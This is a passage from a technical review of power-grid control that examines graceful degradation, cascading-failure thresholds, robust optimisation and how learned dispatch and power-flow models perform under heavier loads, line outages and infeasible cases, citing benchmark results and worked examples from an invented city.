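A second action keeps power on in half the city if the relay delay leaves time for it. A fixed rule that started the generator and shed 25 MW whenever the line was overloaded would do just as well, so the benefit comes more from fast feedback than from learning. If the elastic solver doesn't finish before the relay operates, the whole city loses power, and a policy fast enough to act twice is clearly better.

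Shedding too little load is much worse than shedding too much. Shedding 41 MW disconnects one megawatt more than necessary, while shedding 39 MW blacks out the city. Imitation learning with a squared error penalizes both errors equally. A policy whose errors are spread evenly within 5 MW of the right answer would black out the city half the time and serve about 29 MW on average. If it shed 5 MW more each time, it would never black out the city and would serve 55 MW on average.

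### The degradation curve

A degradation curve plots load served, or limits violated, against distance beyond the faults that the controller's design covered. Let $U$ be the set of situations in the design, $d(s,U)$ the distance of situation $s$ from that set, and $L_\pi(s)$ the load lost under controller $\pi$ once the relays have finished operating. Some loss may be unavoidable, so let $L^*(s)$ be the smallest loss that any permitted action could achieve. A testable definition of graceful degradation is then

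$$L_\pi(s)-L^*(s)\;\le\;\alpha\,d(s,U)\qquad\text{for every } s \text{ in the test range.}$$

On a large grid nobody can usually calculate $L^*$ exactly, but a good elastic solver gives an estimate.

The constant $\alpha$ has to be fixed in advance, since any controller passes if $\alpha$ is large enough. If distance is the number of lines lost beyond N-1, the double outage in the example is at distance 1. The strict solver loses 60 MW more than necessary, so it would pass with $\alpha=60$ MW per line. Counting lines is too coarse to distinguish a rapid but gradual decline in performance from a sudden collapse.

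A finer test keeps two lines out of service and raises demand gradually. The remaining line and the generator can together serve up to 60 MW. Suppose the learned policy acts once and, whenever two lines are out, starts the generator and sheds 25 MW.

| Demand | Strict solver serves | Elastic solver serves | Learned policy serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 MW | 60 MW | 60 MW | 35 MW |
| 70 MW | 0 MW | 60 MW | 45 MW |
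| 85 MW | 0 MW | 60 MW | 60 MW |
| 86 MW | 0 MW | 60 MW | 0 MW |
| 100 MW | 0 MW | 60 MW | 0 MW |

A test that stopped at 85 MW would make the learned policy look excellent, because the policy would beat the strict solver at every demand above 60 MW and serve more load as conditions got worse. The test would miss the failure at 86 MW, where the city loses power.

Grids can behave like this without any controller at all. Yağan (2015), in *Robustness of power systems under a democratic fiber bundle-like model*, analysed a grid in which the surviving lines share a failed line's load equally, and any line above its capacity trips. If every line starts with load $L$ and capacity $(1+a)L$, then after a fraction $p$ of the lines fails, each survivor carries $L/(1-p)$. The survivors hold only if

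$$\frac{L}{1-p}\le(1+a)L,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p\le\frac{a}{1+a}.$$

All the remaining lines fail if the initial loss is above this threshold, and none of them fail if it is below. The invented city has $a=0.2$, so its threshold is one sixth, and losing one line in three would black it out if the generator stayed idle.

Yağan also shows that the final collapse is a sudden jump for any distribution of line loads in this model. With some distributions, no extra line failures give warning of it. *Optimizing the robustness of electrical power systems against cascading failures* (2016) calls a breakdown abrupt when the number of surviving lines falls linearly with attack size and then drops to zero. The linear decline before the drop looks like perfectly graceful degradation.

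Scala and De Sanctis Lucentini (2015), in *The equal load-sharing model of cascade failures in power grids*, found that breakdowns become more abrupt as the grid gets larger. Equal sharing is a crude assumption because real flows depend on the network's layout, and the model also leaves out corrective action by operators. If the finding carries over to real grids, a smooth degradation curve on a small test grid is weak evidence that a national grid would also degrade smoothly.

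Some studies reduce the curve to a single number. *A Topological Investigation of Phase Transitions of Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2014) uses the loading level at which the grid loses half its demand after an attack. This is useful for comparing grids, but a gradual decline and a sudden drop can reach the halfway point at the same loading level.

### Measuring distance

The number of failed components is the easiest measure of distance, but it is a poor measure of severity because the effect of an outage also depends on demand. Even when the same lines fail at the same demand, the results can differ. *Cascading Failures as Continuous Phase-Space Transitions* (2017) models the swings between failures and finds that the outcome depends strongly on the order of the faults. The swings can also prevent the grid from reaching the equilibrium that a steady-state model predicts, which leads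 to a larger cascade.

Physical margins measure degradation on a finer scale. *Reinforcing Power Grid Transmission with FACTS Devices* (2013) multiplies all loads and generation by the same factor and finds the smallest factor at which a line exceeds its limit. With all lines in service and the generator idle, the invented city's factor is 1.2.

Anton and Ilić (2026), in *Unified Diagnostics for Quantifying AC Operating-Point Robustness Under Injection and Topological Uncertainties*, divide each margin by the rate at which a disturbance uses it up:

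$$\text{distance}=\frac{M_x}{\left|dM_x/d\rho\right|}.$$

Here $M_x$ is the remaining margin on a quantity $x$, such as a line flow, and $\rho$ is the size of the disturbance. Each line in the city has 6.7 MW to spare, and each extra megawatt of demand uses a third of a megawatt of that margin, so the distance is 20 MW. The calculation assumes that no protection operates and no equipment switches before that distance is reached, so it can locate the first relay trip but cannot predict what follows.

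A measure of graceful degradation for frequency must account for how frequency changes over time. *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025) looks for the largest factor by which all disturbances of a given shape can grow before frequency violates its requirements or neighbouring parts of the grid drift too far out of step.

These margins also cost money. *Robust AC Optimal Power Flow with Robust Convex Restriction* (2020) reports that, on a 118-bus grid with small random variations in load, a dispatch that avoided violations with 99% probability cost 0.24% more than the ordinary one. That increase is small, but it only buys protection against load fluctuations, not outages.

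### The smallest change that leaves no solution

The city's 20 MW margin assumes that the generator stays idle. If the generator starts, the city can handle a 40 MW rise in demand. The grid sets this higher limit, so it is the same for every controller. If a controller fails before demand has risen that far, a better controller could have prevented the failure.

Chevalier and Wheeler (2025), in *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, calculate this distance for whole grids. They let the load at each bus change by $\delta_i$ and write the DC-OPF limits as $Ap+B\delta+c\le0$, where $p$ holds the generator settings. They then look for the smallest $\delta$ for which no $p$ satisfies the limits.

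To express "no $p$ works" as a formula, they use Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. The limits contradict each other exactly when there are weights $\mu\ge0$ such that

$$A^T\mu=0,\qquad \mu^T(B\delta+c)>0.$$

The weights add the limits together so that the generator settings cancel out, and what remains is an impossible statement. In the invented city with $m$ lines in service, imports are at most $40m$ and the generator's output is at most 20. Together they must equal $100+\delta$. Adding the two limits gives

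$$100+\delta\le 40m+20,$$

which fails once $\delta$ exceeds $40m-80$. The distance is 40 MW with three lines and zero with two. With one line it is −40 MW, meaning that the city is already 40 MW past the boundary, which is the amount it must shed.

The general problem is hard because $\mu$ and $\delta$ multiply each other. A global solver ran for an hour on a 14-bus grid without ruling out even tiny harmful changes. Chevalier and Wheeler therefore compute upper and lower bounds on the answer. A local search finds a harmful change, and its size is the upper bound. For the lower bound, they construct a rule $p=p_0+G\delta$ that adjusts the generators in proportion to the load changes, and calculate how large a change it can always handle.

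The two bounds agreed to within 1% on six of seven test grids. On the seventh, with 118 buses, the smallest known harmful change was about 19% larger than the largest change the rule could handle. On a 57-bus grid, the worst change was a set of small increases and decreases across many loads, which an operator watching total demand could easily miss. The method will not scale well to networks with many thousands of buses, and because it uses DC-OPF, it ignores voltage.

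Past the feasibility boundary, the amount of slack in an elastic formulation can measure degradation instead. Jereminov and colleagues raised the load on an 11-bus grid in small steps beyond its collapse point and tracked how the infeasibility currents appeared and developed.

### Optimisation that limits the damage outside its design range

Ordinary robust optimisation, of which N-k security-constrained OPF is one form, meets every constraint for all data in a chosen set $U$ but guarantees nothing outside it. Enlarging $U$ can be very expensive or leave no solution. *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski, 2006) gives the example of a communication network. Building one that handles an extraordinary surge with everyday delays would cost too much, but the surge traffic shouldn't be lost either, so a reasonable compromise is to allow longer delays within a controlled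 limit.

Their "comprehensive robust counterpart" turns this into a constraint:

$$\operatorname{dist}\big(F_i(\chi(\zeta),\zeta),K_i\big)\;\le\;\alpha_i\,\operatorname{dist}(\zeta,U)\qquad\text{for all }\zeta.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the uncertain data, such as demand, and $\chi(\zeta)$ is the decision taken in response. Constraint $i$ holds when $F_i$ lies in the set $K_i$, so the left side is the size of the violation. When $\zeta$ is inside $U$, the right side is zero and the constraint must hold exactly. When $\zeta$ is outside $U$, the violation may grow by at most $\alpha_i$ for each unit of distance from $U$, which builds graceful degradation into the design. As $\alpha_i$ goes to infinity, the condition becomes ordinary robust optimisation.

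To make the problem solvable, Ben-Tal and colleagues restrict decisions to affine functions of the data, a constant plus a fixed multiple of each input. The constraints must then also vary affinely with the data. An affine function has the same slope everywhere, so they only need to check that each constraint holds throughout $U$ and that its slope in any direction leading out of $U$ is at most $\alpha_i$. In many cases the resulting problem is an ordinary convex or linear program.

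Power grids fit this framework only partly. The method requires the coefficients of the adjustable decisions to be known in advance, but a line outage changes how much each generator adds to each line's flow. The tractable version therefore suits unexpected demand in a DC model better than unexpected outages.

The choice of which constraints may be violated is also critical. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2007), in *Selected topics in robust convex optimization*, apply what they call the "globalized robust counterpart" to soft constraints, whose violation is undesirable but tolerable. A relay threshold is not soft. Suppose the invented city has lost one line, its generator is at full output, and demand rises from 100 to 110 MW. Each remaining line now carries 45 MW, an overload of 0.5 MW per megawatt of extra demand. This satisfies the inequality with $\alpha=0.5$, but the relays still black out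 the city.

A better design would set $\alpha$ to zero for line flows and allow load shedding to grow by one megawatt for each megawatt of demand above 100. An affine rule cannot do this, because if it sheds nothing at every demand between 90 and 100 MW, it also sheds nothing at 110 MW. The right rule has a kink at 100 MW. A neural network can represent the kink but has to learn its location.

### Why a neural network always has an answer

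A typical network passes its inputs through a series of layers, each of which calculates

$$h_{\ell+1}=\max(0,\;W_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell),$$

where $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are numbers fixed in training. The last layer usually leaves out the maximum. Every step is multiplication, addition or replacing a negative number with zero, so any finite input gives a finite output. Nothing in the calculation checks whether the grid's limits contradict each other. A solver can fail because it has conditions to meet before it stops, and the network has none.

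The network is also continuous. Replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two values further apart, so only the matrices can stretch the difference between two inputs:

$$\lVert\pi(s)-\pi(s')\rVert\le\Big(\prod_\ell\lVert W_\ell\rVert\Big)\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

A small change in the measurements therefore produces a limited change in the action. This helps when a sensor is slightly off or demand differs a little from the forecast. However, the limit can be very loose, because the product of the matrix norms may be huge. More importantly, the inequality limits how much the network's actions differ from each other, not how far they are from the right action.

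Suppose a neural network's only input is the number of failed lines in the invented city, and its training covers zero and one. The right amount of load to shed is 0 MW in both cases. If the network learns this perfectly and continues in a straight line, it will also shed 0 MW after two failures, when the right answer is 40 MW. Networks of this kind consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, so they do continue in straight lines far enough from the training data, but the grid's limits don't determine the slopes of those lines.

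Distance from the training data is also different from distance to infeasibility. A double outage at low demand may be unlike anything in the training data but easy for the grid to handle, while a hot evening with every line in service may resemble many training cases but be close to infeasible. If a test varies both distances at once, nobody can tell which one caused a failure.

*PF∆* (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 859,800 solved power flow cases, varies the number of components out of service (zero, one or two) separately from how close the grid is to the limit beyond which no power flow solution exists. Some cases lie at that limit. The paper tests three neural networks that predict voltages, which is a simpler task than choosing actions. On a 118-bus grid, networks trained only with every component in service generally did poorly when one or two were out.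 Adding single-outage cases to the training data improved results on both single and double outages, so some of what the networks learned from single outages carried over to double ones.

In these tests, Newton's method started from a standard flat guess and converged in only 65.7% of the 118-bus cases, many of which were near the limit. When it converged, it was far more precise than any of the networks. Rivera and colleagues kept only cases with a solution, so the benchmark cannot show what a network returns when no solution exists.

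### Why average violations mislead

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained neural networks for dispatch on grids of 57 to 793 buses. Average violations over 5,000 test cases were minor. The researchers also used verification software to calculate upper limits on the worst violation for any combination of loads between 60% and 100% of nominal. These limits were larger than the worst violations in the test cases, perhaps partly because the software can run out of time before it finds the true worst case. Training against the worst case reduced the limits substantially, but the networks take only loads as inputs, so the limits do not cover outages.

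Even an accurate average can hide a few large overloads. For example, two policies might both start the generator in each of 1,000 double outages in the invented city. Policy A sheds 40 MW in 990 cases and 25 MW in the other ten, while Policy B sheds 39.85 MW every time. Both overload the last line by 0.15 MW on average, less than 0.4% of its rating.

If the relay's threshold is 1% above the rating, policy A blacks out the city in ten of the 1,000 cases and policy B in none. If the threshold is exactly at the rating, policy B blacks it out in all 1,000. The hard feasibility rate, the share of cases in which the applied action meets every operating limit after a full power flow, is 99% for A and zero for B under both relay settings. The test has to simulate the relays and count the load still served afterwards to show which policy keeps the city supplied.

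## How do learned dispatch models perform outside their training conditions?

Moderate changes in load usually make a learned dispatch model's errors a few times larger. Larger changes can make its output useless unless an optimiser corrects it. Performance after line outages varies widely, depending partly on whether the model receives the new grid layout as an input.

Nearly all the evidence comes from cases that a conventional solver can still solve, because researchers need the solver's answer to measure the model's error. Only a few experiments test a model on cases where the solver has failed.

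Many of the tests also cover power flow rather than dispatch. A model that can't predict voltages after an outage probably can't choose good generator settings either, but success at power flow is weaker evidence about dispatch, because power flow is the easier task.

### Heavier loads and new limits

*ML-OPF-Bench* has the most detailed results for changed loads. The researchers trained each method on a 118-bus grid and then applied it, without retraining, to two sets of cases with different loads, neither of which includes an outage. The first set roughly doubles the random spread of the loads and keeps the original operating limits. The second, called Active Power Increase, takes its loads and limits from a published, heavily loaded version of the same grid.

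The table shows results for DC-OPF. The error is the average deviation in generator output, as a percentage of average output. The methods set the output of every generator except the slack generator, which has to supply any missing power.

| Method | Error, normal | Error, wider loads | Error, heavy load and new limits | Worst line over its rating by | Slack generator past its limit by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
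| Linear regression | 1.0% | 2.1% | 79.3% | 146% | 1,270 MW |
| Plain neural network | 0.711% | 1.5% | 78.020% | 146% | 1,800 MW |
| Network trained with penalties | 0.4% | 0.8% | 66.4% | 212% | 2,844 MW |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2% | 2.1% | 51.1% | 76% | 711 MW |
| Penalty network, then projection | 0.4% | 1.0% | 13.2% | 0% | 0 MW |

The last two columns are averages for the heavy-load set. A wider range of loads roughly doubled the errors, which many users could tolerate. Under heavy load, every method without a correction step produced settings that no operator could use. The results were no better for AC-OPF, where the plain network's error rose from 0.306% to 87.063%. The graph network's settings were so poor that the power flow failed to converge in every heavy-load case. The plain DC network's dispatch looked 29% cheaper than the solver's only because it broke the limits, so cost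 would have been a misleading measure here.

Most of these networks take only the loads as input, not the new limits, so the test can't separate the effect of heavier load from that of changed limits. In the DC test, five methods exceeded a generator limit by the same average of 206 MW, probably because each still held a generator at its old maximum.

Penalties in training did little to prevent this. The charge for broken constraints exists only during training, where it steers the network away from violations at the training loads and under the training limits. Once training ends, the program no longer calculates it. The weights can also be hard to set even for normal conditions. One method originally used the rule

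$$k_i=\min\left(k_{\text{obj}}\frac{L_{\text{obj}}}{L_i},\;\bar k_i\right),$$

where $L_{\text{obj}}$ is the cost term, $L_i$ the size of violation $i$ and $\bar k_i$ a cap on the weight. When violations persisted, $L_i$ stayed large and the weight stalled at its lowest value, just when a stronger penalty was needed. Liu and colleagues had to redesign the rule to get usable results.

Only two methods kept violations low under heavy load, and both run an optimiser after the network. The DC method takes the network's proposal $\hat P$ and finds the nearest dispatch that meets the new limits:

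$$\min_{P}\;\tfrac12\lVert P-\hat P\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\in\mathcal F,$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the feasible region. This took about 7 milliseconds, against 420 for the benchmark's conventional solver, and cost 3.8% more than the optimum. The reference time seems slow for a linear problem of this size, so the real advantage is probably smaller. If $\mathcal F$ is empty, the projection has no answer either, just like a strict solver.

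The AC method runs a full optimal power flow calculation whenever the neural network's answer fails a check. The answer failed in every test case, even at normal load, so the method always relied on the conventional solver. Its good results are therefore not evidence that the neural network performs well. The method took about 600 milliseconds under heavy load, while the conventional solver alone took about 433 milliseconds on a grid of the same size.

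### Approaching the loading limit

Grid foundation models are a newer approach in which developers train one large network on many grids and loads, hoping it will work on an unseen grid, either as is or after adaptation with a little extra data. In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested three of these models: LUMINA and GridSFM, which predict AC dispatch, and GENCO, which they used for power flow.

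One test raised the load step by step on a 2,000-bus grid that was in the training data of both dispatch models. AC-OPF solutions existed up to a limit of 1.31 times normal load, but LUMINA's training loads reached only 1.01 times normal. LUMINA's dispatch error was 2.5 times smaller than DC-OPF's at normal load but 16 times larger at the limit. From 90% of the limit upwards, no power flow based on LUMINA's settings converged.

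GridSFM, which was trained on loads up to 1.20 times normal, did much better. Its dispatch error stayed below that of DC-OPF, and a power flow from its settings converged at loads up to the limit. Reactive-power violations doubled, to 15% of the generators' range. Performance seems to degrade gradually, though only over loads up to about 9% above the highest training load.

GENCO's errors were more dangerous because an operator relying on it could see acceptable voltages shortly before a collapse. As load rises, voltage falls slowly at first, then very steeply near the limit, and the training data covered mainly the flat part of that curve. On a 118-bus grid, the version of GENCO that its developers had adapted to that grid predicted a much slower fall than the real one.

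### Outages when the model has only the loads

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Liu, Stiasny and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to give a neural network the new layout when the grid's connections change. They built 50 layouts of a 14-bus grid, each further from the original than the last, and trained eight neural networks for power flow.

The "practical" pass mark is lenient. A prediction can pass even when the typical power imbalance at the load buses is twice the size of the loads and the typical error in line flows is about as large as the flows. The table shows the share of predictions that met this standard.

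| Network input | Trained on original layout, tested on all 50 | Trained and tested on all 50 | Trained on original, tested on all 50 with shifted loads | Trained on original, tested on the 20 furthest with shifted loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and loads (PowerFlowNet) | 9.6% | 11.8% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Layout and loads (Graph Transformer) | 18.0% | 19.3% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Each bus's own features | 18.1% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
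| Loads only (five networks) | 17.4–21.8% | 5.7–6.5% | 1.9–3.2% | 0% |

The networks never passed under the double shift, but their pass rates were already low when only the layout changed, with none above 22%. The study is therefore better evidence that these particular networks are poor than that all learned models fail under a double shift.

The first column is more surprising, because the networks that received the layout did no better than those that received only the loads. The training data contained only one layout, so the networks could not learn how to respond when it changed. To handle a changed layout, a network needs both the layout as an input and training on more than one layout.

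A model can also receive part of the topology but lack important information about the lines. LUMINA's inputs leave out each line's resistance, reactance and thermal rating. Jolotia and Pareek multiplied the electrical length of 12 lines in the 118-bus grid, which weakens those lines and gradually approaches the effect of losing all of them. LUMINA returned the same dispatch every time. It was five times more accurate than DC-OPF at normal length, but 1.8 times less accurate at six times that length. An operator can check a prediction without knowing the true answer by calculating whether power balances, but this check did not reveal the problem because LUMINA's imbalance stayed at 136 MW at every length.

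### Outages when the model has the new layout

GENCO receives the grid's full layout and the electrical properties of each line. It predicts the voltages, calculates the power imbalance at each bus, and uses the imbalances to update its prediction, repeating this for a fixed number of rounds. The process resembles Newton's method, except that the corrections are learned.

Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) trained GENCO on a 2,000-bus model of Texas with up to two components out of service, and tested it with up to 20 out. They measured the imbalance at each bus relative to the power the bus supplies or draws. GENCO's median imbalance was 2.85 times lower than that of a DC power flow with one component out, and still 1.5 times lower with 20 out. The error grew gradually as more components were taken out.

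This N-20 test is probably the best evidence for graceful degradation in a learned grid model, but it was easier than its name suggests. The 20 failed components were scattered at random over a large grid, whereas a storm takes out neighbouring lines. The researchers excluded cases in which the grid split into islands and about 12% of the generated training cases, which did not converge. DC power flow is also a weak baseline because it ignores voltage magnitudes.

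Learned models look worse when error is measured close to the fault. Jolotia and Pareek removed heavily loaded lines and measured the imbalance only within three connections of the change. On the 118-bus grid, the adapted GENCO's error rose by a factor of up to 5.5 after outages of one to five lines, and by a factor of up to 20 when they added a line, as operators do when they switch in a spare. In both tests, the error stayed below that of a DC power flow.

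GridSFM also handled removed lines better than an added one. After lines were removed from the 2,000-bus grid, the reactive-power violation at the nearest generators stayed below 10% of their range. Adding a heavily used short line raised the violation from 23% to 482%. The error in generation cost stayed at 1.1%, so testing cost alone would not have revealed the problem.

### A mean error that hides a failure

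In *A Unified Power-Grid Representation for Reuse Across Network Structures and Computational Tasks*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison, keeping the loads, generation and voltage settings fixed and solving each case with zero, one and two lines out. They gave the model the new layout each time. The table shows the error in voltage angle, which largely determines how much power flows along a line.

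| Grid | Mean error, N-0 / N-1 / N-2 | Largest error, N-0 / N-1 / N-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | 0.00014° / 0.00016° / 0.00017° | 0.0008° / 0.0027° / 0.0035° |
| 2,000 buses | 0.0260° / 0.0262° / 0.0264° | 1.01° / 1.01° / 1.01° |
| 25,000 buses | 0.0038° / 0.0038° / 0.0038° | 0.072° / 28.4° / 28.4° |
| 70,000 buses | 0.205° / 0.207° / 0.207° | 1.35° / 1.35° / 1.26° |

On the 25,000-bus grid, the mean error is the same to four decimal places, but the largest error grows almost 400-fold. In one of the 56 single-outage cases and two of the double-outage cases, the lost line left one to three buses only weakly connected to the rest of the grid, and the model missed the large change in angle there. The mean barely changes because 56 cases with 25,000 buses each give 1.4 million angles, so three errors of 28.4° add only about 0.00006° to the average.

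The outage had its effect at those few buses, so they matter more to an operator than the other 24,997. Huang and colleagues also kept a case only if all three versions converged with acceptable voltages, which removed the outages most likely to cause serious trouble.

Much of the accuracy comes from conventional calculation. After the network makes its prediction, the model corrects it in four rounds, using the equations of the new grid layout. Each round is comparable to one iteration of a standard power flow method. A version trained without these rounds had a mean error of 0.585° on the 25,000-bus grid, about 150 times that of the full model. The design is good engineering, but its accuracy is weak evidence that a neural network can cope with an outage by itself.

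The same study also tested a network that ranked the generators whose voltage settings should change to bring voltages back within their limits. The procedure then tried larger and larger groups of these generators, checking each attempt with a conventional power flow program. On six of eight grids, the success rate was the same with zero, one and two lines out.

The outages barely made the task harder on most of these grids, because a randomly chosen line on a large grid is nearly always far from the voltage problem. On the 3,120-bus Polish grid, success fell from 100% to 80% because one outage, in six cases, left the low-voltage buses beyond the reach of every adjustable generator. A better model with the same controls would probably have failed in those cases too.

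### Would wider training data solve the problem?

Developers can reply, with some support, that these models only need more varied training data. On the 118-bus grid, Puech and colleagues found that training on single outages was enough for GENCO to handle double outages about as well. When the training data included both single and double outages, GENCO's mean power imbalance, as a percentage of the average power at a bus, was 0.28% with no components out and 0.69% with two out.

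Closeness to the point beyond which no power flow solution exists affected accuracy far more than the number of outages did. Near that point, GENCO's mean imbalance was about 80 times larger than in ordinary cases. Training it mainly on such difficult cases improved its results on them but worsened its results on the rest. The worst single errors were very large for every network in the comparison, often several times the average power at a bus.

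Training on varied data can even make a network worse if the network doesn't receive the quantity that varies. In the tests by Liu, Stiasny and colleagues, training on all 50 layouts slightly improved the two networks that used the layout, but the five that received only loads fell from about 20% to 6%. For those five, the same loads could have different correct answers in the training data, depending on the layout. A network trained on squared error then tends towards the average of those answers, which may not suit any layout.

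Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, tried several kinds of variety in training. They trained three networks on grids of 30, 57 and 118 buses and tested them on an unseen 500-bus grid. Training on all three grids worked about as well as training on the best single one, but clearly worse than training on the 500-bus grid.

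Random changes to the electrical values of the lines helped more, cutting one network's error by up to 54.6%. A network that doesn't take line values as input did not improve significantly. Extra random outages helped one network but could make the other two worse. The researchers hadn't checked whether the grids with extra outages were still connected or solvable, so invalid training examples may partly explain the poor result.

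Simply adding more cases of the same kind is a slow way to reduce violations. Liu and colleagues trained networks on between 1,000 and 35,000 cases and fitted curves of the form

$$m(N)=A\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $m$ is the error or violation, $N$ the number of training cases and $N_0$ a reference size of 10,000. For the plain AC network, $\alpha$ was −0.555 for the error in generator output and −0.154 for the violation of reactive-power limits. On those figures, halving the error takes about 3.5 times as much data, while halving the violation takes about 90 times as much. The second curve fits the measurements only loosely, so 90 is a rough number, but the difference is large.

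More data can also improve a model's accuracy on familiar cases without helping it on unfamiliar ones. GENCO's error on the original layout of the 118-bus grid kept falling as the data used to adapt it to that grid grew from 1,000 to 250,000 solved cases. Its error on layouts with an added line stopped falling at about 10,000 cases, and at 250,000 it was still more than ten times the error on the original layout.

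There is a geometric reason to expect trouble when more components fail than in training. In the DC approximation, a matrix $B$ describes the network, and each line $e$ contributes a term $b_ea_ea_e^\top$, where $b_e$ reflects how well the line conducts and $a_e$ marks its two ends. An outage removes the line's term. Any weighted average of training cases therefore has the form

$$B_0-\sum_e f_e\,b_ea_ea_e^\top,$$

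where $B_0$ is the intact grid and $f_e$ is the combined weight of the cases in which line $e$ is out. If no training case has more than $k$ lines out, the $f_e$ add up to at most $k$. A grid with $k+1$ lines out needs $k+1$ of them to equal one, so it can't be a blend of training cases, and the network has to extrapolate. Jolotia and Pareek use an argument of this kind for lengthened lines. It doesn't prove that the network will fail, and GENCO's results with up to 20 components out show that extrapolation can work reasonably well on average.

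Foundation models are trained on the widest range of data, but they still perform worst on unseen grids. On an unseen grid whose size and electrical properties lay within LUMINA's training range, LUMINA's dispatch error was 17 times that of DC-OPF, and the power flow converged for only 22% of its answers. A version of GENCO trained on 100 grids had an average imbalance of 11.07 MW on the 118-bus grid, compared with 2.30 MW for a DC power flow.

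After further training on 1,000 solved cases from that grid, GENCO outperformed the DC method. This is useful for planning studies, which involve thousands of similar calculations, but less so in an emergency, because anyone who can solve 1,000 cases of the damaged grid can also solve the current case directly.

### When there is no feasible solution

Tests on infeasible cases are rare, and none of those below lets the model shed load or measures how many customers keep their power. Jolotia and Pareek took dispatch tests furthest, raising the load on the 2,000-bus grid to 10% beyond the last point with an AC-OPF solution. GridSFM still returned settings. The power flow did not converge for 40% of them, and the other 60% must have broken some operating limit, since no setting could meet them all. The average reactive-power violation was 67% of the generators' range.

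Nothing in GridSFM's output distinguished these answers from its earlier ones, which arguably makes them worse than an error message. A simple rule of cutting every load by about 9% would also have done better. The test had scaled all loads by the same factor, so this cut would have returned the grid to a point with a known solution. An elastic solver could probably have cut less load by choosing where to cut.

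*Scalable Self-Supervised Learning for Multiphase AC-OPF in Distribution Systems with Topology Reconfiguration* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes infeasible cases in training. Like the earlier network by Nguyen, Deka and colleagues, its network takes the switch positions as input and is trained to minimize cost plus a penalty for constraint violations. It therefore learns to make a weighted compromise on infeasible cases, much as an elastic solver does. If the remaining violations exceed a threshold, a repair step adjusts the settings.

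Learned dispatch models reportedly run up to about a thousand times as fast as IPOPT on grids of up to 8,500 nodes, with near-zero violations. A case that is far from feasible can't have near-zero violations, so this result mainly concerns cases with a feasible solution. For cases without one, a comparison with an elastic solver that uses the same penalties would be more informative.

The method also depends on a power flow calculation that repeatedly updates the voltages. Its mathematical guarantee of convergence requires

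$$\frac{\lVert Y_{LL}^{-1}\rVert_\infty\, s^{\max}}{(v^{\min})^2}<1,$$

where $Y_{LL}$ describes the network, $s^{\max}$ is the largest power at any node and $v^{\min}$ the lowest voltage. The invented city at the end of three parallel lines shows what this means. There the left side becomes $XP/V^2$, with reactance $X$, demand $P$ and voltage $V$. At the point of voltage collapse, $P=E^2/(2X)$ and $V^2=E^2/2$, where $E$ is the source voltage, so the ratio is exactly 1. The guarantee runs out just where the steady state does. It can cover cases in which the operating limits conflict, but not those in which the voltage has no equilibrium.

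GENCO provides the most favourable comparison with a solver that has failed, though on a different task. State estimation works out the voltages across the grid from noisy and incomplete measurements, and control rooms need it before they can calculate a dispatch. The standard method, weighted least squares, looks for the state $x$ that best explains the measurements $z_i$:

$$\min_x\sum_i\left(\frac{z_i-h_i(x)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2.$$

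Here $h_i(x)$ is the value that measurement $i$ should have in state $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is its typical error. With too few or badly corrupted measurements, the least-squares calculation may not converge. Puech and colleagues found that GENCO's error was on average only about 11% higher in cases where least squares did not converge than in cases where it did.

That is graceful degradation, but the grid itself was healthy. It had a true state, and the difficulty was estimating it from poor data. The result doesn't carry over to a severe outage that leaves no feasible dispatch, because there is then no correct answer to recover. The test grids were also small, with 14 to 118 buses, and on the larger ones least squares was more accurate whenever it converged. Least squares also has an elastic version, which adds a small penalty for departing from the previous estimate and would usually produce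 an answer even with sparse measurements.

GENCO also outperformed least squares when the grid model was wrong. The researchers generated measurements from lines whose electrical values differed from those given to both methods. Least squares treated the incorrect values as exact, rejected some valid measurements as errors and failed to converge more often. GENCO's relative advantage grew with the size of the discrepancy. This is some evidence that a learned model can use live measurements that contradict the grid model, at least when the errors in line values are modest. Listing a tripped line as in service would be a much larger error.

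## How do learned grid-operation policies perform after several outages?

Learned policies can keep a small simulated grid running through single line outages, including a few not in their training data. The evidence that they can handle several simultaneous outages is much weaker. A simple rule that simulates every action and picks the best one often does as well as learned policies or better, if it has time to finish.

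A grid-operation policy makes a series of decisions, while a dispatch model solves one case at a time. The policy can correct an early mistake, but a poor switching decision can also leave the grid worse off an hour later. How much we can learn from a test depends mainly on whether the multiple faults were absent from training, whether the policy was compared with a solver that could relax its constraints, and whether the simulator included relay action.

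### The decision loop in Grid2Op

At each five-minute step in RTE's simulator Grid2Op, the policy receives the state of the grid, including generation, demand, line flows and connections, and chooses an action. The simulator applies the action, updates demand and renewable generation, runs a power flow and returns the new state with a reward.

A policy can switch a line, change a generator's output, curtail wind or solar power, use a battery or split a substation. Each simulated substation has two busbars, the conductors that its lines, generators and loads connect to. Moving some of these connections to the second busbar turns one node of the network into two, which sends power along different paths. Splitting a substation this way costs almost nothing, whereas generator owners expect payment for changing their output.

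The difficulty is the number of possible arrangements. For a substation with $n$ connected elements, of which $m$ are generators, loads or batteries, van der Sar and colleagues give the number of usable arrangements as

$$2^{n-1}-(2^m-1).$$

The first term counts each arrangement once, since swapping the two busbars gives the same arrangement. The second removes the arrangements that leave generators, loads or batteries on a busbar with no line. Four lines, two generators and one load can be arranged in 57 ways. A 14-substation grid has 178 such actions, and a 36-substation grid has 66,810, nearly all of them at a single large substation.

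Learned policies rarely make every decision. In most designs, a fixed rule keeps the policy idle until the most heavily loaded line reaches about 95% of its rating. Other rules reconnect lines when the simulator allows it or return substations to their normal arrangement once the danger has passed.

### What survival leaves out

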